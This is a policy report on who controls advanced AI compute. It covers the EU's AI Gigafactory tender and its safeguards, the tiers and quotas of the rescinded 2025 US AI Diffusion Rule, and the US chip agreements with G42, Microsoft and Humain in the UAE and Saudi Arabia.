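An AI Gigafactory is a commercial data centre, partly publicly funded, with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factory. The Council adopted the law needed to create them in January 2026, and EuroHPC opened a tender in July for four medium and three large sites. Medium sites must start with the equivalent of 25,000 H100s and grow to 75,000, while large sites must start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000 (about 1.6 billion TPP).

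The EU does not use TPP for this count. For chips that are not on its own list, the tender calculates a score at each bit length:

P = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (I × BW ÷ f) + 1 ÷ C)

C is the number of operations per second the chip can sustain, and BW is its memory bandwidth. I is a number of operations per byte, fixed for each bit length, and f is a constant, 0.001. The slower of calculation and memory limits the score. With the H100's data-sheet figures at 16 bits, the memory term is about 838 trillion operations a second and the calculation term about 990 trillion, which gives a score of about 454 trillion. A weighted sum across bit lengths then expresses each chip's performance in H100 equivalents. TPP, the US measure, does not include memory bandwidth, so the EU and the United States can rank the same two chips differently.

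#### Ownership

Under the regulation, the EU can support a gigafactory in two ways. It can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and own the corresponding part for at least five years, or it can commit to buying machine time of equivalent value. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, written before the call, indicated that bidders would choose between the two. The tender adopted only the second, so the public authorities will buy machine time but own none of the chips.

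Participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. If they match it exactly, the public share of computing time is at most about 34%, and the operator sells the rest. The EU has committed only about €1 billion, and up to €4 billion more depends on its next long-term budget. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public money as "guaranteed demand" for industry. A guaranteed customer has some influence over an operator, but less than the owner of a supercomputer.

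#### Safeguards on outside participants

Each consortium's coordinator must be headquartered in the EU and controlled by EU companies or citizens. Control includes majority ownership, vetoes, board appointments, and financial or commercial ties. The site must be in an EU country, and the consortium cannot subcontract core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU. A public governance body of the Commission and the states that provide money must approve any change of ultimate ownership or move of critical assets abroad.

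The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) records that member states strengthened the safeguards on consortium members from outside EuroHPC. The tender is still open to companies from 64 countries and territories, including the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India, but not China. Brazil and Singapore also qualify, although BIS named both in November 2026 as places with a higher risk of diversion.

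| Country | Association to Horizon Europe | Companies can join a consortium | Companies can coordinate, or the country can host | Users can seek the EU's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Almost complete | Yes | No | Yes |
| Switzerland | Complete | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Pillar II only | Yes | No | Yes, as the regulation is worded |
| United States | None | Yes | No | No |

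The condition in the last column depends on where users reside or are established, so the Irish subsidiary of an American or Chinese company meets it. For chips, the US headquarters test catches the Chinese subsidiary, whereas the EU relies on separate screening to do so.

#### The missing ban on high-risk suppliers

Before the law passed, Bertuzzi's *EU AI facility projects open to foreign participants* (2025) reported that the Commission would require European investors to hold a majority and would exclude high-risk vendors. "High-risk" is the EU's usual term for suppliers such as the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) described both conditions as part of the adopted regulation.

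The adopted text contains neither. Only the coordinator must be under EU control, so non-European investors could hold most of a consortium's capital. Under the regulation, consortia are to consider the security of the supply chain, and the suppliers they select are subject to the same eligibility rules as the consortia. A company established in China would fail the tender's country test, but the position of its German subsidiary is less clear. The main test for ordinary consortium members is the country of establishment, but under the tender's guidance on ownership, control from an ineligible country can lead to rejection or the end of a contract.

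#### Cooperation agreements with other countries

The regulation still includes the "AI gigafactory Cooperation Agreement" after negotiations, and defines it as an agreement between EuroHPC and a non-EU country that determines which of that country's companies can join consortia and use the machines. Companies from a country that has signed one, or has "a similar agreement with the Union", are in principle exempt from the restrictions on outside participants.

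The EuroHPC JU tender applies this broadly, accepting trade and technology councils, digital partnerships, digital dialogues, semiconductor partnerships and Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative that the EU has signed. Governments wrote most of these texts for other purposes, and a digital dialogue need not include any promise about who may use AI chips. The legal category remains, but in this tender it does little to show whether a country can be trusted with compute.

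### Declarations, monitoring and misuse

Each company that bids for a gigafactory must state where it is established, and the coordinator must file a declaration on who owns and controls it. Bidders must also report foreign financial contributions of €4 million or more per country over the previous three years. EuroHPC can reject a company that fails to prove its origin.

The rules for the machines' users are less precise. The tender requires "a robust screening mechanism" for access requests but leaves bidders to design it. Screening and several other matters together account for 15 of the 100 points in the technical evaluation. The public governance body must approve access agreements with non-EU entities that "might raise concerns" about the EU's security or interests, but someone at the gigafactory has to notice the concern before officials can consider it.

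The biggest customers are exempt from the EU's conditions on data residency and sovereignty. A large American cloud company, for example, could rent part of a gigafactory and resell it without meeting them, though it would still have to screen its own users. EAIF (2026), a federation of European AI industry associations, had asked the EU to reserve the capacity for European organisations and to require prior approval for all others. It objected in particular to giving publicly funded compute to the large cloud companies whose dominance the project is meant to reduce. EuroHPC accepted that a gigafactory may need such customers in its early years, but it asks bidders to plan for a wider customer base later.

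After a gigafactory opens, its hosting entity must send the Governing Board an audit report every January, with data on how users spent the EU's computing time. The public governance body regularly checks what types of users have access. Like the customer lists that BIS requires, these checks show who uses the machines. Neither the regulation nor the tender's screening rules require anyone to inspect the models.

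The permitted purposes have also widened. Under the 2021 law, EuroHPC's supercomputers were to focus on civilian uses. The European Commission proposed to allow "civilian and security applications", but neither category appears in the adopted article. Gigafactories can take on dual-use work, which has both civilian and military applications, if they add stronger security, though they do not have to handle classified data.

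In the best-documented misuse of European supercomputers, intruders logged in with researchers' stolen passwords. Computing centres in Germany, Britain and Switzerland shut down several machines in May 2020 as a result, and security staff linked some of the attacks to cryptocurrency mining. These were national machines, since EuroHPC's first supercomputers did not open until 2021. But EuroHPC users also log in remotely, and anyone with a user's valid password has the same access as that user.

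There is no well-known case of an approved EuroHPC user deliberately passing machine time to an excluded organisation. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because a researcher could run a foreign colleague's code under an approved project and the usage records would show only the expected user consuming the expected hours.

### American chips in European machines

JUPITER runs on NVIDIA processors. LUMI in Finland and Alice Recoque, France's new flagship, use chips from AMD, another American company. The gigafactories will probably depend on the same suppliers. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and the American chip designer Qualcomm as a follow-up to the EU-US trade deal, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Euronews' *EU opens call for seven gigafactories to train next generation AI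 technologies* (2026) reported that the project has been repeatedly criticized for relying on foreign chips.

Reliance on American processors is hard to reconcile with the tender's aim that infrastructure should be "immune from extraterritorial interferences". An EU-controlled coordinator can make it harder for a foreign court to obtain data from the site, but it cannot stop the US government from restricting the next delivery of processors, and American re-export rules still apply to those already installed. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 illustrated the risk by placing some EU members in a less favoured tier than others.

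EuroHPC is paying for European alternatives. JUPITER's design includes a section based on Rhea, a general-purpose processor from the French company SiPearl. DARE, a EuroHPC project with a budget of €240 million, began work on European processors and AI accelerators in 2025. The gigafactory tender encourages bidders to introduce European hardware in the second phase if they judge it mature enough. It sets a firmer expectation for software, with a European-controlled system for running the facility due within four years of opening.

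Designing processors in Europe would not remove American influence altogether, because TSMC makes Rhea in Taiwan and the foreign direct product rule could still apply to it. A European processor would give Europe a second source of supply if NVIDIA or AMD could not deliver. That benefit is still some way off for AI, since Rhea cannot replace the processors that do most of JUPITER's AI work.

Other allies have funded domestic computing capacity. Canada announced a C$2 billion compute strategy in December 2024, with up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing, up to C$700 million to attract investment in private data centres and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies buy compute. Britain has built Isambard-AI in Bristol with about 5,400 NVIDIA chips, and Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000. Japan built its national supercomputer Fugaku around processors from the Japanese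 company Fujitsu, but in 2025 it chose NVIDIA to supply the accelerators for Fugaku's successor.

These governments now control who uses the machines. A Canadian agency, for example, can give priority to a Canadian hospital. A dispute with Washington would weaken the agency's position only gradually, as chips failed or became outdated and it had to ask American companies for replacements.

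## The three country tiers of the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. The rule sorted countries into three groups, usually called tiers, and set a quota of computing power for each country in the middle tier. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The quotas never limited a sale, but the rule shows how much computing power the Biden administration was willing to let its partners have, and what it wanted from them in return for more.

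### Who was in each tier

Since 2022, BIS had focused on keeping even small numbers of advanced chips out of China and other embargoed countries. The 2025 rule dealt with large numbers of chips going anywhere else. BIS wanted the biggest clusters to stay in places with a low risk of diversion. It also accepted that foreign companies needed chips to find useful applications of AI, and that US companies might need data centres abroad to keep their lead.

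The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Ten were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight were the remaining Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), Japan, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS said it chose these partners because their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and because conditions there would encourage companies to use AI in the common interest of the United States and its allies.

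A company with both its site and its headquarters in this tier could buy any number of chips without a licence. It first had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the tier or rent those companies enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. For purchases totalling 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller also had to send the certificate to BIS.

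The bottom tier was Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes China. Nothing changed there, and BIS kept its presumption of denial.

Almost every other country fell into the middle tier. *Navigating New US AI Controls*, a guide by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, gives India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates as examples. Switzerland, Singapore and several NATO members, such as Portugal and Greece, were also in it. BIS did not publish an assessment of each country, so the Polish government could not tell from the rule which of the two grounds it had failed on.

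### Quotas and small orders

Each middle-tier country had a total quota of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count towards it, and chips that broke or left the country freed quota for new ones. BIS would presume approval until the quota ran out and then refuse further applications. Each application needed a purchase order, which made it harder for a company to reserve quota for chips it might never buy. Licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four.

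The quota was the same for every country in the tier. Estonia, with about a thousandth of India's population, had as much as India.

A government could raise its quota by up to 100% if it assured the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. The rule included a list for countries that had given such assurances, but the list was empty when the rule was published. An exporter that needed a larger quota could give BIS the names of foreign officials to contact, in effect asking Washington to open talks with its customer's government.

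A separate exception for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify that it was under the limit, and the seller had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more. BIS counted only licensed chips towards the country quota, so small orders used none of it. Thirty unrelated buyers ordering the maximum could together have received more than their country's three-year quota in one year.

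| Route | Who shared the limit | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | One corporate group | 26.9 million a year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | All licensed buyers under a country's quota | 790 million for 2025–2027 | about 50,000 |
| Ordinary licence, with government assurances | The same buyers | up to 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| National validated end user | One company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000 to 320,000 |
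| Universal validated end user | One company worldwide | a share of its own computing power | depends on its size |

### Universal and national validated end users

The Diffusion Rule split the validated end-user scheme for data centres into a universal and a national version.

Only companies headquartered in the first tier could apply for the universal version. One approval let them build in any country outside the bottom tier, within limits on where they put their chips. A universal user could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power in countries outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. BIS said it would decide on complete applications within 30 days, as appropriate, and asked for 180 days' notice before the first chips went to a new data centre.

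The national version was open to companies from the first two tiers but covered one country at a time. BIS set its ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster sizes that developers would need to train the largest models. In the first quarter of 2025, the ceiling for one company was lower than the quota for a country, but it was set to rise to more than six times that quota by 2027. Several national users could operate in the same country, each with its own ceiling, and their chips did not count towards the country's quota.

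BIS's text was inconsistent about what the host government had to do. One passage said the United States "may" seek assurances before approving a national user, while another made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. If either government ended the arrangement, the company could lose its status.

#### The security duties

Validated users had to accept far more supervision than an ordinary chip buyer. Their data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited assessor had to confirm this every year. Rooms with the main servers could not have windows, and each site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

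Anyone with unescorted access had to pass vetting. BIS excluded people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a bottom-tier country, and required extra checks on anyone who had worked for a company from one. The data centre also had to prove that it no longer depended on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from those countries. A company that had built its network with Huawei equipment might have to replace much of it.

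Users also had to keep usage logs, prevent uses that enabled censorship or unlawful surveillance, and store the most advanced models' weights, which the rule controlled as well, on dedicated devices. They needed permission to train such a model outside the first tier, or to rent machines to a company from outside that tier for such training. BIS largely left other rented computing alone, including running already trained models. Still, these duties gave officials more influence over how people used the chips than the headquarters test does.

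Validated users had to report their chips twice a year, site by site, including any they had lost, broken or sold. National users also had to list their customers and show how they would verify that the chips were still in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers.

### How three buyers would have fared

#### An American cloud company in Malaysia

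If an American cloud company had computing power equal to one million H100s, universal validated end user status would have let it place the equivalent of up to 500,000 outside the United States, including up to 250,000 outside the first tier and up to 70,000 in Malaysia. Its Malaysian data centre could have been larger than Malaysia's entire quota under ordinary licences.

The company would have had to notify BIS of the site, wait 180 days and then report on its chips every six months. Because the limits were percentages, once it reached the ceiling in Malaysia it could have added another 7,000 H100s there only by increasing its worldwide total by 100,000, while keeping at least half of that total in the United States.

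It could also have applied for national validation in Malaysia, where the ceiling would reach 320,000 H100s in 2027 regardless of how many chips it owned elsewhere. With either approval, it could have used the site to run its models for users, but it would have needed BIS's permission to train one of the most advanced models there.

#### An Indian company

An Indian data-centre company that wanted 20,000 H100s would have been well over the small-order limit. Its supplier would have applied for a licence with a signed order for about 317 million TPP, or 40% of India's quota. The quota could cover only two orders of that size. Hughes Hubbard warned of a race between importers for each country's quota.

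National validation would have allowed an Indian company up to 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) predicted that approval would depend on an agreement between the US and Indian governments, because this was so much computing power for one company. A company could therefore have met every security standard and still been refused because of a diplomatic dispute.

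The quota exceeded the Indian government's plans at the time. The IndiaAI mission aimed for 10,000 to 18,000 processors nationwide, according to the Takshashila Institution. Even if all of them had been H100s, they would have used little more than a third of the quota. Pressure on the quota would have come from private builders. A column in Business Standard lists Tata Communications, Larsen & Toubro, Yotta, Jio and others, and states that together they faced a limit of 100,000 chips a year, rising to 320,000 in 2027. BIS's rule applied that ceiling to each validated company separately, so the column understated what they could buy. The mistake suggests that the rule was hard to follow, even for people with a good reason to read it closely.

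#### A Polish university

A university in Warsaw could have ordered 400 H100s without a licence. The order would have totalled 6.3 million TPP, about a quarter of the small-order limit. The exporter would have collected the university's certificate, told BIS before shipping and sent BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days of the shipment.

However, the exception did not cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country. Universities often buy servers from a local reseller after a public tender. A Polish reseller with 400 H100s in stock could not have used the exception to supply a university, although an exporter in California could have. A university in Berlin could have bought the same chips from a German reseller with only the first-tier paperwork.

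The rule would have affected the Polish university's purchasing more than its research. The university could have kept using a supercomputer in Germany for anything except training one of the most advanced models, which few universities could afford anyway.

### The argument for caps

BIS argued that some risk of diversion remains even with a reliable buyer in an allied country. Chinese companies had already bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. If officials cannot prevent all diversion, they can still limit how many chips could be diverted from any one place by limiting how many are there.

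Suppose smugglers obtained a tenth of the chips under a country's quota, or 5,000 H100s. Running at their theoretical peak, these chips would take about 234 days to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold for the rule's control on model weights. Training runs often achieve around 40% of the peak, which would extend the time to about 19 months. Without a quota, a tenth of a country's chips could be many more than 5,000.

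The protection was weaker than this example suggests, because smugglers can collect chips from several countries. If they took a tenth of the quota from each of ten countries, they would have 50,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about two months at 40% of peak performance. BIS's quotas limited the damage from any one careless country, but the middle tier had well over 100 countries, so the combined limit was loose, at more than five million H100s.

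The other main argument was that the cap gave companies a reason to improve their security. Few data-centre owners would pay for annual audits, guards and staff vetting if they could buy as many chips without them. BIS said that the quotas would encourage companies to qualify for validation. The worldwide licence requirement would also have let officials see where large numbers of chips were and who was using them.

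BIS also wanted the largest clusters and newest models to spread in stages, to give researchers time to study the risks of each generation and develop safeguards before it reached more countries. Meanwhile, customers everywhere could use the most advanced models through hosted access, which the rule placed no new restrictions on.

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, defended the rule by saying that managing security risks "requires trade-offs", Outlook Business reported. The AI company Anthropic also supported the rule, but in April 2025 it recommended lowering the limit for small orders because smugglers could exploit it. This concern was reasonable, since thirty buyers could together exceed a country's quota in a year.

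### Objections and replies

#### A line through the EU single market

The first tier left out Poland and 16 other EU members. European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič responded on the day the rule was announced, saying that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

Goods normally move between EU countries without customs checks. Under the rule, sending chips from Germany to Poland would have been a re-export to a middle-tier country, so a German company would have needed BIS's authorisation to move them to its own Polish data centre. EU members also apply a common regulation on dual-use exports, so it is hard to see why BIS judged Germany's measures against diversion adequate and Poland's inadequate. Differences in how well each government enforces the regulation could explain this, but BIS published no comparison of their enforcement.

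EuroHPC shows how badly the tiers fitted European institutions. The first-tier exception required the owner of the chips to be headquartered in a first-tier country. EuroHPC owns the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany but is headquartered in Luxembourg, which was not in the first tier. Read literally, the rule would have excluded new chips for JUPITER, Europe's most powerful AI supercomputer, from the exception, even though Germany was in the first tier.

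European universities would have been well within the limits, but this was less true of the gigafactories that the EU was beginning to plan. At its full size of 100,000 H100s, one large gigafactory in Poland would have used up even a doubled quota for the country. Its operator would have had to become a national validated end user, so an EU-funded project would have needed Washington's approval.

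#### Resentment among partners

India objected to the rule as much over status as over chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarised an April 2025 meeting of Indian and American officials, companies and experts. The predominant view in India was that the rule would hamper AI model development and keep American companies from building infrastructure there. TRUST, a technology partnership the two governments had announced two months earlier, aimed to promote both activities. Gulf governments also objected and later negotiated their own agreements.

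BIS partly addressed this by offering a higher quota to governments that gave assurances. But a government that already considered itself a partner had to make new promises to get what Belgium received automatically. There was some reason for caution about India. The Business Standard column mentions reports that an Indian company imported 1,100 NVIDIA chips from Malaysia and re-exported them. One such case can justify checks on exporters but does little to justify a ceiling on the whole country.

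The resentment came partly from how the scheme was meant to work. A quota gives anyone a reason to offer assurances or pay for better security only if some country might reach it, and a quota that low will annoy the governments it affects.

#### Chinese suppliers

Chip companies and cloud providers warned that tight limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers, according to TechRound. A country that builds its data centres around Huawei's processors will train its engineers on Huawei's software and may keep buying from Huawei after the American limits end. The United States would then lose both sales and influence over how that country uses AI.

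In 2025, though, Huawei had few chips to offer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. The 2027 ceiling for a single national validated end user was higher than Huawei's entire projected output for 2025. The objection was stronger for later years, since the quotas ran until the end of 2027 and Chinese production could grow by then.

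#### The burden of enforcement

BIS expected the rule to add 800 submissions and estimated that a licence filing would take 29.6 minutes on average, but the form would have been a small part of the work. A validated user also had to trace its suppliers and investors, account for its chips, and pass a FedRAMP High audit, which can take many months. BIS would have had to check these claims in dozens of countries while keeping a running total for each quota.

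The Takshashila Institution argued that India lacked the regulatory capacity to track different chips against a TPP limit in real time. BIS had planned to keep that count itself from purchase orders and publish the totals. But BIS's method favoured whoever applied first, so an Indian ministry would still have needed its own figures to decide which projects should get priority.

The Trump administration's BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* recounts. The charge of excessive complexity is hard to dispute, because a supplier had to know the buyer's location, headquarters, previous orders and validation status before it could tell which limit applied. Some of this complexity came from exceptions that BIS added to spare ordinary buyers, and a simpler rule with the same quotas would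 have been harsher on the Polish university.

### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. In its statement, BIS blamed the rule for stifling innovation, burdening companies and undermining diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The web version announced a rescission, while the PDF said that BIS had "initiated" one.

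The difference mattered because an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release, so the Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, where it had already replaced parts of the earlier controls. Exporters could ignore the new country quotas with some confidence, but it was less clear whether they could rely on the rule's new licence exceptions, or which of the older requirements still applied. Morrison Foerster describes particular confusion about provisions that restated earlier BIS guidance. The most important example was the headquarters test, which BIS did not restate until 31 May 2026 (Tolomia, 2026).

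A replacement was slow to arrive. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). In its regulatory plan, BIS then promised a formal rescission by the end of the fiscal year in September (Miller & Chevalier, 2026), but it missed that date by about seven weeks.

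#### The Government Accountability Office's decision

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress and GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress a special procedure for overturning it.

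The Commerce Department argued that the announcement was only a first step towards a new regulation and merely told the public how officials would use their discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on 12 May, accepted this argument for the planned rescission, which was not yet final, but rejected it for the instruction not to enforce the existing rule. BIS had made that instruction a blanket one, had asked for no comments and was acting as if the rule were already gone. The instruction therefore counted as a rule itself, and BIS should have submitted it to Congress.

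GAO compared the case with a 12-month period in which the Education Department suspended penalties for missed student-loan payments. That policy had not changed borrowers' legal obligations, because they still owed the money and interest continued to build up. BIS, by contrast, had in practice removed the need for licences, certificates and reports, and had said this would have a "significant positive impact" on the market.

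The decision did not bring the Diffusion Rule back into force. Pillsbury, another law firm, noted that BIS had not submitted the announcement and had not indicated whether it would. The rule was still formally valid, and according to GAO, BIS had not followed the required procedure when it promised not to enforce it. Most companies had little reason to start complying, since BIS was the agency that would have had to punish them.

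On 19 November 2026, BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's quotas, tiers and most of its other provisions through a new rule on renting chips abroad. BIS said it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

### What a rule that never ran can teach

Because the quotas were never tested, nobody can say whether they would have reduced smuggling, how many companies would have accepted the security duties in return for more chips, or how many buyers would have turned to Huawei. The rescission does not settle these questions, since BIS had no results from the quotas to base it on. It followed a change of president and complaints from industry and allies.

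Some weaknesses were visible in the published text before the rule was tried in practice. Small orders might together exceed a country's quota, and the first-tier exception would not cover a supercomputer whose owner was based in Luxembourg. BIS invited comments only after the rule had taken effect. Consulting European governments on a draft might have revealed the second problem, though it would also have given companies time to buy chips before the limits applied.

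Governments' reactions are better evidence because they did not depend on enforcement. Officials in Brussels and New Delhi learned in January 2025 that Washington would rank its partners publicly, and four months later that it could abruptly drop the ranking. Belgium lost its advantage over Poland through no fault of its own. A middle-tier government that had started to tighten its controls in the hope of a higher quota would have gained nothing, and would have good reason to ask for a signed agreement next time.

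The United States also gave up the half-yearly reports that validated users would have filed, the first of which would have been due in the summer of 2025. Each report would have included a count of the advanced chips at each site and, for national users, a list of customers. BIS did not have these reports when it returned to the problem in November 2026 and named five countries with a high risk of diversion.

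## Chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia belong to neither Five Eyes nor AUKUS, and the Diffusion Rule placed both in its middle tier. Since 2023 BIS has required licences for exports of advanced chips to either country. Both have won better terms by negotiating with Washington over particular companies and construction projects. In return they have offered security promises, weaker ties with China and money for American data centres.

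### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company used to work closely with Huawei and own shares in Chinese technology firms. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House of Representatives' China committee asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. By then the company had begun to phase out Chinese hardware, and it soon sold its Chinese investments.

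In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they had developed in consultation with both governments. G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and accepted limits on who could use Microsoft's technology and for what.

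The companies have not published the agreement. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. Despite the agreement's name, the power to enforce it therefore lay with Microsoft, which had just invested $1.5 billion in G42. The US government's own leverage came from export licences.

Microsoft later obtained several licences. In November 2025 it reported that it had installed chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 of NVIDIA's older A100s, and that BIS had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September. Measured by peak 16-bit speed, these equal about 6,800 and 19,000 H100s. Microsoft used the installed chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It ran the machines itself, so customers had hosted access and Microsoft could close their accounts.

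### What the governments agreed in 2025

During his May 2025 visit to the Gulf, President Trump attended the launch of a planned 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42 will build the campus and several American companies will help operate it. The computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. The two governments promised to strengthen checks on customers' identities.

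The announcement did not specify how much of the campus American companies would use. Press reports at the time described a plan for up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies in the UAE. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, also mentions 100,000 chips a year but does not make clear whether they would go to G42, the American cloud company Oracle or both.

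In return, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a venture between OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The White House said the UAE would finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had issued the first licences under the agreement, for American companies' projects, after the UAE settled plans for matching investment.

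Saudi Arabia negotiated through Humain, a state-backed AI company that it launched the same week in May 2025. Humain announced a first order of 18,000 NVIDIA GB300s, a more powerful successor to the B200. It also announced a partnership with AMD. Its plans had grown by November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain said it would buy 600,000 NVIDIA chips, and that Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt (MW) data centre in Saudi Arabia for his company xAI.

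Hours later the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to G42 and Humain. It did not make clear whether the limit applied to each company or to both combined. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but did not publish them.

Even one allocation of 35,000 GB300s would be more than two and a half times the quota that all ordinary licensees in the UAE would have shared over three years under the Diffusion Rule. NVIDIA lists the GB300 at about 15,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 60,000 per chip and 2.1 billion for the allocation.

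### From announcements to running machines

The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster. TechGist Africa's *G42’s Stargate UAE* describes G42 as its developer and OpenAI and Oracle as its operators. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, said the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the developer had finished the first two buildings a few months late.

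A completed building may not have its chips yet. Epoch AI listed no working compute at the site in November 2026, but its latest satellite image was a year old. It projected that the two buildings would hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, based on 8-bit performance. That is about 100,000 GB300s, so the chips allowed under G42's 2025 licence would have filled at most about a third of the space. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the site will reach its full gigawatt in January 2028.

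Some machines are already running in Saudi Arabia. In August, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that systems built on AMD's MI355X chips were serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

Humain's latest plan with NVIDIA involves far fewer chips than the 600,000 it spoke of in 2025. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports about 27,000 processors, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026 and a newer generation in 2027. An unnamed American customer will get 50 of the plan's 84 MW, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

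Money and electricity also limit the pace. In November 2026 Humain signed loans worth up to $667 million with a state infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million is for processors that would use about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for grid connections that could eventually supply 1 GW.

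| Stage | G42 and Stargate UAE | Microsoft in the UAE | Humain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, starting with 1 GW | $15.2 billion of spending, 2023–2029 | 600,000 NVIDIA chips; 500 MW site for xAI |
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300s in 2025; no licence needed from July 2026 to April 2027 | Equivalent of about 26,000 H100s by late 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300s in 2025 |
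| Shipped | No public count | Equivalent of about 6,800 H100s by late 2025 | Some AMD systems; no public count |
| Switched on | Buildings for 200 MW complete; no confirmation that chips are running | Yes | AMD systems, since August 2026 |

### The July 2026 rule and G42's deadline

BIS stopped requiring licences for the UAE's main chip buyers on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists those who can now receive advanced chips there without one:

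- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

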